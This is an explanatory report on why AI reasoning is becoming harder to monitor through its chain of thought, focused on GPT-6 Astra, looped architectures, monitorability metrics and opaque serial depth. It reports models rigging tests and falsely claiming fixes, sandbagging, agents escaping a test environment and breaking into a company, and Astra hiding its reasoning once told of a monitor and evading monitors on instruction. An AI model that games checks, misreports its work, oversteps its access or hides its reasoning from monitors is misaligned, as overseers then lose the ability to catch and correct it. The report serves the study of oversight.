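# Why AI reasoning is becoming harder to monitor: architecture, capability and the prospects for reversal

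## Chain-of-thought monitoring and the rival explanations for its decline

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading the reasoning they write down before they answer or act. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People were already arguing about the cause. Critics blamed a change in the model's design, OpenAI's chief scientist expected monitoring to get harder whatever the design, and other researchers had warned a year earlier that training could also make models harder to monitor. Whether developers can reverse the decline, and what they would have to give up to do so, depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

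The drift extends beyond one company's model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports pre-release tests of new models indicating that several properties monitoring relies on are weakening.

### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which performs its own mathematical operations on the output of the layer below. Researchers call the numbers inside the stack activations. The model uses the output of the top layer to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and runs the stack again to predict the one after. Most language models use a form of this design called a transformer.

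Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text and code, which produces a base model. Later they apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. It works as a scratch pad because everything the model has written is fed back into its first layer when it computes the next token. Users first got CoTs by asking ordinary models to think out loud. Reasoning models learn to write them through reinforcement learning (RL). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as letting pretrained models form their own chains of thought.

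In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that developers using reinforcement learning mostly reward the final result rather than the chain of thought. The chain of thought is therefore under less pressure to look good than the answer is, and it may reveal things that a developer would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

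### What a monitor does with the text

A CoT monitor is an automated system, typically a second language model, that reads the CoT together with other relevant records and flags anything suspicious. Overseers can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a case from OpenAI's tests. The researchers gave a model a coding task that nobody can complete honestly, so if the program passes its checks, the model must have subverted them. In one run, the model considered tampering with the program's clock and wrote in its CoT that this was "arguably cheating". In another, it rigged the checks, wrote nothing about doing so, and told the user that it had implemented the fix. A monitor that reads the CoT can easily flag the first run but has very little evidence for flagging the second.

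In practice, the CoT is one of several sources of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and alert a person if necessary. OpenAI replayed the records of a July 2026 incident through this system. In that incident, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the CoT contributed.

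Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down incriminating reasoning. On hard tasks it has to write out its reasoning, because a transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps between one token and the next and needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks it does not have to, but tends to anyway. This tendency is a less reliable basis for monitoring, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

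### Monitorability, legibility and faithfulness

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, a model that reasons candidly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word for what overseers can tell from any available evidence, including actions and outputs, but the dispute over Astra is mostly about what they can tell from the CoT.

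Legibility is the narrower question of whether a person can read and follow the text. A CoT in clear English may still leave out something the overseer needs to know.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the real causes of the model's answer. Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by giving two models hints about how to answer exam questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. These figures may overstate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. They also found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures.

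A CoT can also be unfaithful without making monitoring harder. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. For this reason, OpenAI tracks monitorability and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability.

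### Putting a number on it

The measure that Guan and colleagues use multiplies two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs containing the behaviour in question that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without it that the monitor correctly lets pass. Their product is the square of their geometric mean, hence the name:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model sabotages its task in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the sabotaged runs and passes 90 of the honest ones, g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that tosses a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every run gets 1 × 0 = 0.

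More familiar scores, such as accuracy or F1 (which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct), change with how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor has both rates at 0.99. If half of all runs contain sabotage, its F1 is 0.99. If only one run in a hundred contains sabotage, half of its flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.66, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Under a score that changes in this way, a new model could look harder to monitor just because it misbehaved less often than the old one.

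To apply the formula, researchers must know whether the behaviour occurred in each run, and Guan and colleagues establish this in three ways. In outcome-property tests, the result shows whether it occurred, as in the impossible coding task. In process tests, they choose problems with only a few known solution routes, and the monitor looks for one of those routes in the CoT of a correct solution. A wrong answer may still have followed a valid route, so these tests have no reliable negatives, and the researchers set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1.

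Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can tell exactly which answers the intervention changed. In these tests, researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change swayed the model. Suppose a model picks one of four options 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint has added 60 points, so it must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the cases where the model picks that option with the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those cases gets the maximum TPR score, and one that flags fewer gets a proportionate score. For the TNR, the researchers take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

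This is a lenient standard. If the model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, the hint causes 16 in 17 of the answers that match it. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still score 1.

Small effects can also make monitorability appear to fall. In one long RL run at OpenAI, it seemed to drop in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the metric was measuring chance fluctuations. Under a stricter filter, the later part of the run had too few valid cases to report.

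### Two stand-ins

All of these tests work only if the model shows the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, and a well-behaved model may not show it. Researchers also track two abilities they can test without waiting for misbehaviour.

No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), AISI measures it with mathematics problems that the model must answer without written working, and rates each problem by the minutes a strong competition student would need to solve it. The higher the rating of the problems a model can solve this way, the more reasoning it could in principle leave unwritten.

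But a model that can work silently may still write everything out, because of the tendency that Korbak and colleagues describe. A low score does not guarantee safety either. In one of OpenAI's tests, the tools a model needs do not work, and the model misbehaves if it claims to have done the job anyway. Such a lie takes hardly any reasoning, and Guan and colleagues found cases in this test where the CoT did not reveal it.

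CoT controllability is how often a model can change its written reasoning as instructed while still doing the task. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of asking a genetics question and forbidding the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake, and used it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI concluded in March 2026 that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. That judgement needs revisiting because Astra has since been found to control its CoT better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

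However, following an instruction is not the same as evading a monitor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* tests instruction-following because deliberate evasion is hard to measure. Current models seem to lack reasons to evade, and when testers supply one, a model may fail because it is unreliable or may honestly admit what it is doing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) notes that it is an open question whether higher controllability lowers monitorability. According to the Russian business site Инк, models with more control over their CoT were no better at getting past monitors in some of OpenAI's trials.

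### Three explanations

The architecture explanation starts from a report in the technology publication The Information, shortly before Astra's release. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), the report said OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times for each token. The extra passes produce no text. On this view, a model with more passes can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so the CoT contains less of what an overseer needs, and the remedy is to limit or remove the loops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might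 add more and more loops. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. This addresses only part of the concern, because a legible CoT can still omit what an overseer needs.

Those who favour the capability explanation reply that every transformer does computation between tokens that it doesn't write out, and that a better model gets more done in that computation. The machine-learning writer Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the CoT. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model of ordinary design, and he compares the effect to moving up from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. If this is right, removing the loops would make monitoring easier only by making the model worse. Pachocki told critics that monitoring could become more challenging "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI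 has an obvious interest in an explanation that doesn't blame its design, and his remark is equally consistent with training or capability being the cause.

The training explanation attributes the decline to what developers do after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. RL that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in readable English, and a penalty on length trains the model to skip steps. Training answers to look good may also make the CoT look good, because the same weights produce both. Even using a monitor to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks can, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. If this explanation is right, two models of equal ability and identical design should differ in monitorability if their training differs, and the remedy should also lie in training.

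More than one of these explanations can be true. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found evidence for each. Better text prediction in base models and some architecture changes raised no-CoT capability, while RL and training on model-generated data could raise CoT controllability. The study calls both measures "imperfect proxies", yet concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

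The explanations are also hard to distinguish in a finished product. Looping gets more performance out of a model of a given size, so a looped model may well be more capable, and its developer will usually have changed the training as well. A simple comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cannot separate the effects of architecture, capability and training. To do that, researchers need models that differ in only one of these.

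### Grades of reversal

Reversal here means restoring monitorability at the same level of capability, with a stated expense, loss of speed or amount of extra effort. It can happen to different degrees.

The easiest way to reverse the decline is within the same model, by changing a setting or training it further. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so a developer might improve monitorability by setting a model to reason for longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that one method of further training substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

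Where neither works, a developer may still be able to reverse the decline in its next model by choosing a different design. Guan and colleagues describe one such tradeoff, which they call a monitorability tax. The developer deploys a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The results are similar and the model is easier to monitor, but the computing costs more. The developer may also lose some capability, since Guan and colleagues say in one place that the smaller model matches the larger one and in another that it is slightly less capable.

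The last grade is reversal in name only: monitorability returns, but only if the developer gives up capability and runs a weaker model.

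## What theory predicts from added depth and from greater capability

To restore monitorability, a developer has to act on whatever makes a model write down its reasoning. More than a year before Astra's release, researchers had a theory of why models write their reasoning down. Both the architecture explanation and the capability explanation start from that theory.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

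In a transformer with 48 layers, layer 20 uses the output of layer 19 for the current token and, through a mechanism called attention, for earlier tokens. It can't directly use the output of layer 21 or any later layer, even for earlier tokens. Those outputs can affect layer 20 only through the token that the model writes at the end of each pass, which goes back in at the first layer.

Korbak and colleagues argue from this that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the CoT. Each step that depends on the result of the previous one must occupy a later layer. If the chain reaches the top layer unfinished, the model can continue it only by writing a token and starting again from the bottom layer.

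The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A transformer can do an enormous amount of parallel work in one pass without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to a result in computational complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including a standard form of planning, can't be solved by any system limited to a few sequential steps. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

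This only shows that the model must write something. To show that people can understand it, Korbak and colleagues also need the premise that pretraining on human writing leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words as people do. They also assume that the worst harms require hard reasoning. They think this is likely for acts such as sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, since these require planning and concealment. But they leave the question open, because people increasingly trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks in which a harmful act might take very little thought.

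### The need to write and the habit of writing

The argument applies only to the reasoning a model must write down, which may be very little. If a chain of reasoning takes 200 sequential layers, a 48-layer model can complete it in five passes, with four written tokens in between. A monitor could learn very little from four tokens. Reasoning models write far more than that, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much on their tendency to do so even when they don't need to.

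This leaves both explanations incomplete. Added depth and greater capability reduce only a model's need to write out its reasoning, so for monitorability to fall, its habit of doing so has to weaken too. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the length of the CoT, or a model's awareness that someone is monitoring its reasoning, could weaken that habit. A length penalty is a training choice, so the training explanation may account for the weaker habit where the other two do not.

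Monitoring can fail even when a model cannot reach its answer without a CoT, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

Besides the training effects described earlier, Korbak and colleagues describe a less direct one. If human raters see the CoT, it may influence their ratings, which developers then use to train the model. They also list new architectures as a threat to monitorability, since these may let a model do longer chains of reasoning in its internal states.

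The paper later lists growing capability among its limitations, because as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning out. All three explanations for Astra's decline had therefore been published before Astra existed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* mentions similar concerns about training procedures, data sources and continued scaling.

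### How loops add hidden serial depth

Hidden serial depth is the longest run of dependent steps between two written tokens. Measured in layers, it is about L for an ordinary transformer with L layers. If a looped model runs the whole stack T times for each token, then

hidden serial depth ≈ L × T

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance. It has 48 layers and runs them four times by default, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Every loop reuses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the model takes up no more memory than it would with a single pass.

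Some designs loop only the middle of the stack and run the remaining layers once:

hidden serial depth ≈ L_fixed + T × L_loop

Suppose a 48-layer model runs 12 of its layers four times and the other 36 once. Its depth is 36 + 4 × 12 = 84, or 1.75 times what it would be without loops. The same calculation applies to Astra if, as Kahn reports, OpenAI looped only part of the model. Outsiders can't do that calculation without the layer counts, though Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

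Both formulas assume that information can't travel from a late loop on one token to an early loop on the next. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If all the loops share one cache, the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop produced for the previous token, so information goes back down the stack without passing through text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that the depth of such a model grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Two looped models with the same T could therefore differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do outside the text.

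A model may also have more depth than it can use. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. According to Raschka, its developers found that further passes brought hardly any gains and made training much slower and more expensive. The formulas give an upper limit on hidden reasoning, so experiments have to establish how much a model actually does.

### Published bounds on opaque serial depth

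Counting layers works for familiar designs, but researchers have no agreed definition of a layer for unfamiliar ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through these operations that passes through nothing people can interpret, such as a written token. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the model can add two pairs at once and then add the subtotals. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so making a layer wider adds very little depth.

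Finding the shallowest way to carry out a network's computation is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion. Text length hardly affects these figures, since even the longest text the larger model accepts accounts for only 340 of its 11,662 steps.

A developer can also make a model much larger, and perhaps more capable, without making it deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters in total but only 28 layers. The same software gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3, which had only 12 billion parameters.

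Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a slightly different version of the measure. For a standard transformer with L layers of width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. A 48-layer model would have a depth of 3,936, and running all its layers four times would raise that to 15,744. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written CoT above 17,000, so four loops would take this fairly shallow model close to the top of their range.

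These numbers depend heavily on what researchers count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated steps, carrying numerical states from one step to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the states between steps can't be interpreted, but only 1.1 times if they can.

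Sheffield and colleagues count a CoT as interpretable if its tokens got their meanings from pretraining on material that people can understand, even if later reinforcement learning makes the text unreadable. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins. It also means that a low depth is no evidence against the damage that the training explanation describes.

The only published figure for Astra's depth is a rough one from Pachocki, whom Sheffield and colleagues quote as saying that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, Astra included, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That rules out anything like a model that reasons in its internal states for a thousand steps, which would have a thousand times the depth of a single pass. But Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors if, as Sheffield and colleagues think possible, those models were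 about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Depth has grown so slowly in open models that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with added depth having contributed significantly.

### How greater capability reduces the need to write

A better model can get by with less text even if its depth stays the same. Suppose a problem takes n dependent steps, each step uses c layers, and the model has a hidden serial depth of D layers. Before it can finish, it has to write at least this many tokens:

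⌈nc / D⌉ − 1

For example, a problem with 24 steps that use 8 layers each requires 192 layers in sequence. A 48-layer model needs four passes and must write at least three tokens between them. If it loops its layers four times, D rises to 192 and it can answer without writing any reasoning. If the developer instead keeps the original design and trains a better model that needs only 4 layers per step, the reasoning takes 96 layers, so two passes and one written token are enough. If that model has also memorized half of the intermediate results, only 12 steps remain. These fit into 48 layers, so the model can answer without writing any reasoning, as the looped one does.

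Real reasoning doesn't divide so neatly, but the formula shows how the two explanations are related. Looping raises D, while greater capability lowers n and c.

Several kinds of improvement count as greater capability here. A model can learn to pack more steps into each pass. Sheffield and colleagues discuss research from 2024 that trained models to do this, and they note that it leaves depth unchanged. A model can also recall what it once had to derive, just as a person who knows that 25 × 25 is 625 doesn't need to multiply. Finally, it can make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens to recover from them, which Wang and colleagues include in their account of the capability explanation. Such corrections are additional to the minimum in the formula, but a monitor may learn a lot from them.

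However, skill and memory can't replace depth indefinitely. A lookup table could answer any question in very few steps, but it would have to be exponentially large. Sheffield and colleagues report that complexity theorists doubt there is a good general way to save depth by adding a modest amount of width. Loops raise the number of dependent steps a model can perform in one pass, but if D stays fixed, some problems will always require too many, however good the model becomes.

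A more capable model will also be given harder tasks, and it may still need to write out its reasoning to do them. Monitorability could therefore fall on a fixed set of test problems but stay the same on the longest and hardest tasks. That would be somewhat reassuring if the worst harms require long planning.

### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations lead to different expectations in four comparisons.

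| Comparison | If added depth is the cause | If greater capability is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained weights, run with more loops | Monitorability falls even where task scores stay the same | Monitorability falls only where task scores rise |
| A looped and an unlooped model of equal capability | The looped model is harder to monitor | Both are equally easy to monitor |
| Successive models from before looping | Little change, as long as depth stays level | A gradual decline as models improve |
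| Developers who do not use loops | Their models stay monitorable as they improve | Their models become harder to monitor as they improve |

Changing the number of loops in a finished model is the cleanest of these tests, because the weights and training stay the same. Wang and colleagues did this with Ouro and found lower monitorability on some tasks but not on others. Finding no change would be only weak evidence against the architecture explanation, since a model that learned to work with four loops may not be able to use eight.

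When researchers compare separate looped and unlooped models, the predicted result depends on what they hold equal. If the models are the same size, the looped one is deeper, and the architecture explanation predicts that it will be harder to monitor. If they have the same effective depth, such as 24 layers run twice against 48 run once, it predicts no difference, because the hidden serial depth is the same. Finding no difference in that case would count against the idea that looping makes monitoring harder beyond the effect of added depth, but not against the idea that depth makes it harder. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of matching and found no systematic disadvantage for looped models, though the models also differed in their training.

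Models from before looping can show whether a decline in monitorability requires added depth. Open models deepened only slowly in that period, so if their monitorability fell markedly, added depth would be a poor explanation. But developers were also changing their training methods, which could explain the fall as easily as greater capability could. Such a fall also would not show that loops are harmless, because they could make an existing decline steeper.

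Developers are hard to compare because outsiders seldom know which ones use loops. AISI found a decline across new models, but without knowing their architecture, nobody can sort them into looped and unlooped to see whether loops are responsible. Developers also learn from each other's models. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one might inherit some of its dangers, so a developer who avoids loops could still end up with a less monitorable model.

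### Why architecture and capability are entangled

Developers add loops to get better results for their money. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, but Raschka notes that running the same layers twice nearly doubles the computation. Kahn and Raschka are making different comparisons. A looped model needs more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but it may perform as well as a larger one. Adding loops will usually make a model more capable as well as deeper.

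The design may therefore act through capability. Loops let a model do more reasoning in one pass, which raises its no-CoT capability, so it needs to write less. If so, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that either a model's design or better text prediction can raise its score, so a finished model's score cannot show which one did.

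A comparison of equally capable models can therefore be misleading. Suppose researchers match a looped and an unlooped model on no-CoT capability and find them equally monitorable. Looping may still have made the first model harder to monitor, because it may be how that model got its no-CoT capability. To measure the whole effect of looping, researchers should match the models on what they can do when allowed to write out their reasoning.

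These two kinds of capability need not rise together. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason at greater length in text, which Sheffield and colleagues say is how developers have added serial computation so far. This lengthens the whole chain of reasoning without deepening the hidden part, which is the combination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues want. The effect of removing a model's loops therefore depends on how the developer would otherwise get the same results. If the alternative is a larger ordinary model that writes just as little, as Raschka's argument suggests, removing the loops would not make the model easier to monitor. If the alternative is a model that writes more, the loops have reduced monitorability somewhat, and removing them could restore it but would take more computing.

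## GPT-6 Astra compared with the models before and after it

The fullest comparison of Astra with its predecessor is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra was substantially less monitorable, and the breakdown of the results gives some clues to the cause.

### Where monitorability fell

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on both models, along with three newer ones, and scored them with g-mean². It used three monitors. One saw the prompt and the CoT, another saw the prompt and the model's actions and outputs, and the third, a full-context monitor, saw everything.

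Longer CoTs are generally easier to monitor, so OpenAI compared the models at similar lengths. With the CoT-only monitor, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most CoT lengths, though the gap narrowed as the CoTs got longer. Astra also scored lower with the full-context monitor for most output lengths. It scored higher only with the monitor that was given just the actions.

That last result is partly a real improvement. In two of the tests, Astra more often disclosed in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored higher only because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them. Some of the remaining gains came from the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

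Most of the loss in CoT monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. Users choose an effort setting rather than a length, so this comparison is closer to what an overseer would see in practice.

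In three tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. This suggests that OpenAI could recover some of Astra's lost monitorability by making it reason for longer, at a higher cost per task.

Two other tests showed no such recovery. Changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its CoT gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. More text of this kind wouldn't help a monitor. Wording also mattered in the shorter CoTs on the impossible coding tasks, where Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI attributes most of the gap on these tasks to the monitor's borderline decisions. It says Astra's wording is consistent with more motivated reasoning but does not necessarily show deliberate concealment.

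GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in these comparisons, so it judged its own CoTs as well as Astra's. Its own style may be easier for it to interpret. The gap might have been larger or smaller with another monitor.

The fall in monitorability also affects OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the CoT, so a model that writes less might receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Other results don't have this problem, such as those from very hard hacking exercises in which OpenAI planted a target the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Astra's behaviour has probably improved,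 but the flag counts are a poor measure of how much.

### What Astra does when it knows about a monitor

OpenAI used the same planted target to test how Astra responds to being monitored. Since Astra rarely attacked the target unprompted, the testers told it to and measured how many successful attacks a CoT-only monitor caught. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, the monitor caught all of them. When the testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its CoT, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much shorter CoTs, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no CoT at all. The full-context monitor still caught every attack.

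The model and the task were the same in both conditions, so Astra cannot have needed the text it left out. Added depth or greater capability could explain why it was able to attack without writing anything, but not why it wrote less after reading one sentence about a monitor. That drop reflects a weaker tendency to write, which Korbak and colleagues had warned might happen if a model knew someone was reading. OpenAI's summary describes Astra as having both less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words.

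The effect does not appear in every test. When testers asked Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice exam, the monitor caught it about as often whether or not they had told it about the monitor.

When testers instructed the models to evade monitors, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially against monitors that read only the CoT. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, which here means hiding necessary reasoning inside text that looks ordinary and unrelated. The company concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a CoT.

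That conclusion assumes that the harmful part of a task is the part the model needs to write out. A model could write out the harmless steps of a long task and leave out one harmful decision, without using any hidden code. This is a reason to take seriously Bürger and colleagues' finding that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its CoT.

OpenAI also asked Astra to be more monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, but the monitor caught no more of its cheating than before.

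### The rise in controllability

OpenAI measured CoT controllability with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the CoT. Longer CoTs are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between CoTs of similar length. The results below are for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, with the odds of success calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Model | CoTs that followed the instruction | Odds of success |
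|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

In one example, testers asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else in their CoT. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. To follow this instruction and still answer correctly, a model has to find the answer without writing about it, so controllability depends partly on no-CoT capability.

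Astra's gain in controllability over GPT-5.6 Sol is about three times the previous gain in percentage points. But the odds rose by a factor of about 11 in the earlier gain and about 8 in Astra's, so controllability was already rising quickly before Astra. Kahn describes looping as a method OpenAI used for its new model, so if GPT-5.6 Sol had no loops, looping cannot explain the earlier gain.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the CoT directly. It found that Astra's controllability increased during RL, which had not happened with previous models. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout RL, so it can't explain the increase alone. The architecture could still have helped Astra learn this kind of control faster. OpenAI has not reported the comparison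 needed to test this, which would be with a version of Astra trained the same way but without the loops.

OpenAI also found that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together. The same underlying ability could explain both, but many things improve from one generation of models to the next, so a correlation across a few generations is weak evidence of a causal link.

In his essay, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki describes another way training might shape the CoT without grading it directly. OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning, and it hid the CoT of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to protect it from supervision. But newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, exchanges with other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI was trying to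 keep. Pachocki also blames gains in capability. Models are increasingly able to manipulate their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without putting their reasoning into words.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, based on a person with knowledge of the model's development. Pachocki complained of "confused reporting". In his reply, he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not deny that OpenAI had used loops. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping, which implies that there is some.

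OpenAI has disclosed less in its formal publications on the model. The system card has a short section on data and training that does not describe the architecture, and its section on monitorability refers to "architectural changes" without naming any. Pachocki does not discuss looping in his essay either. Raschka still treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour. The best-supported position is that OpenAI staff have acknowledged through the press that the model uses limited looping, and that Pachocki has confirmed a rough bound on depth. The public still does not know how many layers are looped, how many passes are made or how the loops share stored results.

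In the system card, OpenAI rules out architecture as the cause of the rise in controllability, but not as a cause of the rise in no-CoT capability or the fall in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper and now an OpenAI researcher, went further in a public post, saying that OpenAI believed the fall in monitorability came from "a jump in intelligence" and not from architecture changes or direct pressure on the CoT. OpenAI's later study of the stages of training found that some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability, which makes that explanation harder to accept without a direct test.

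Outsiders may eventually get more information through regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The European Union's code of practice has developers report those evaluations to the EU's AI Office.

### How much Astra can do without writing

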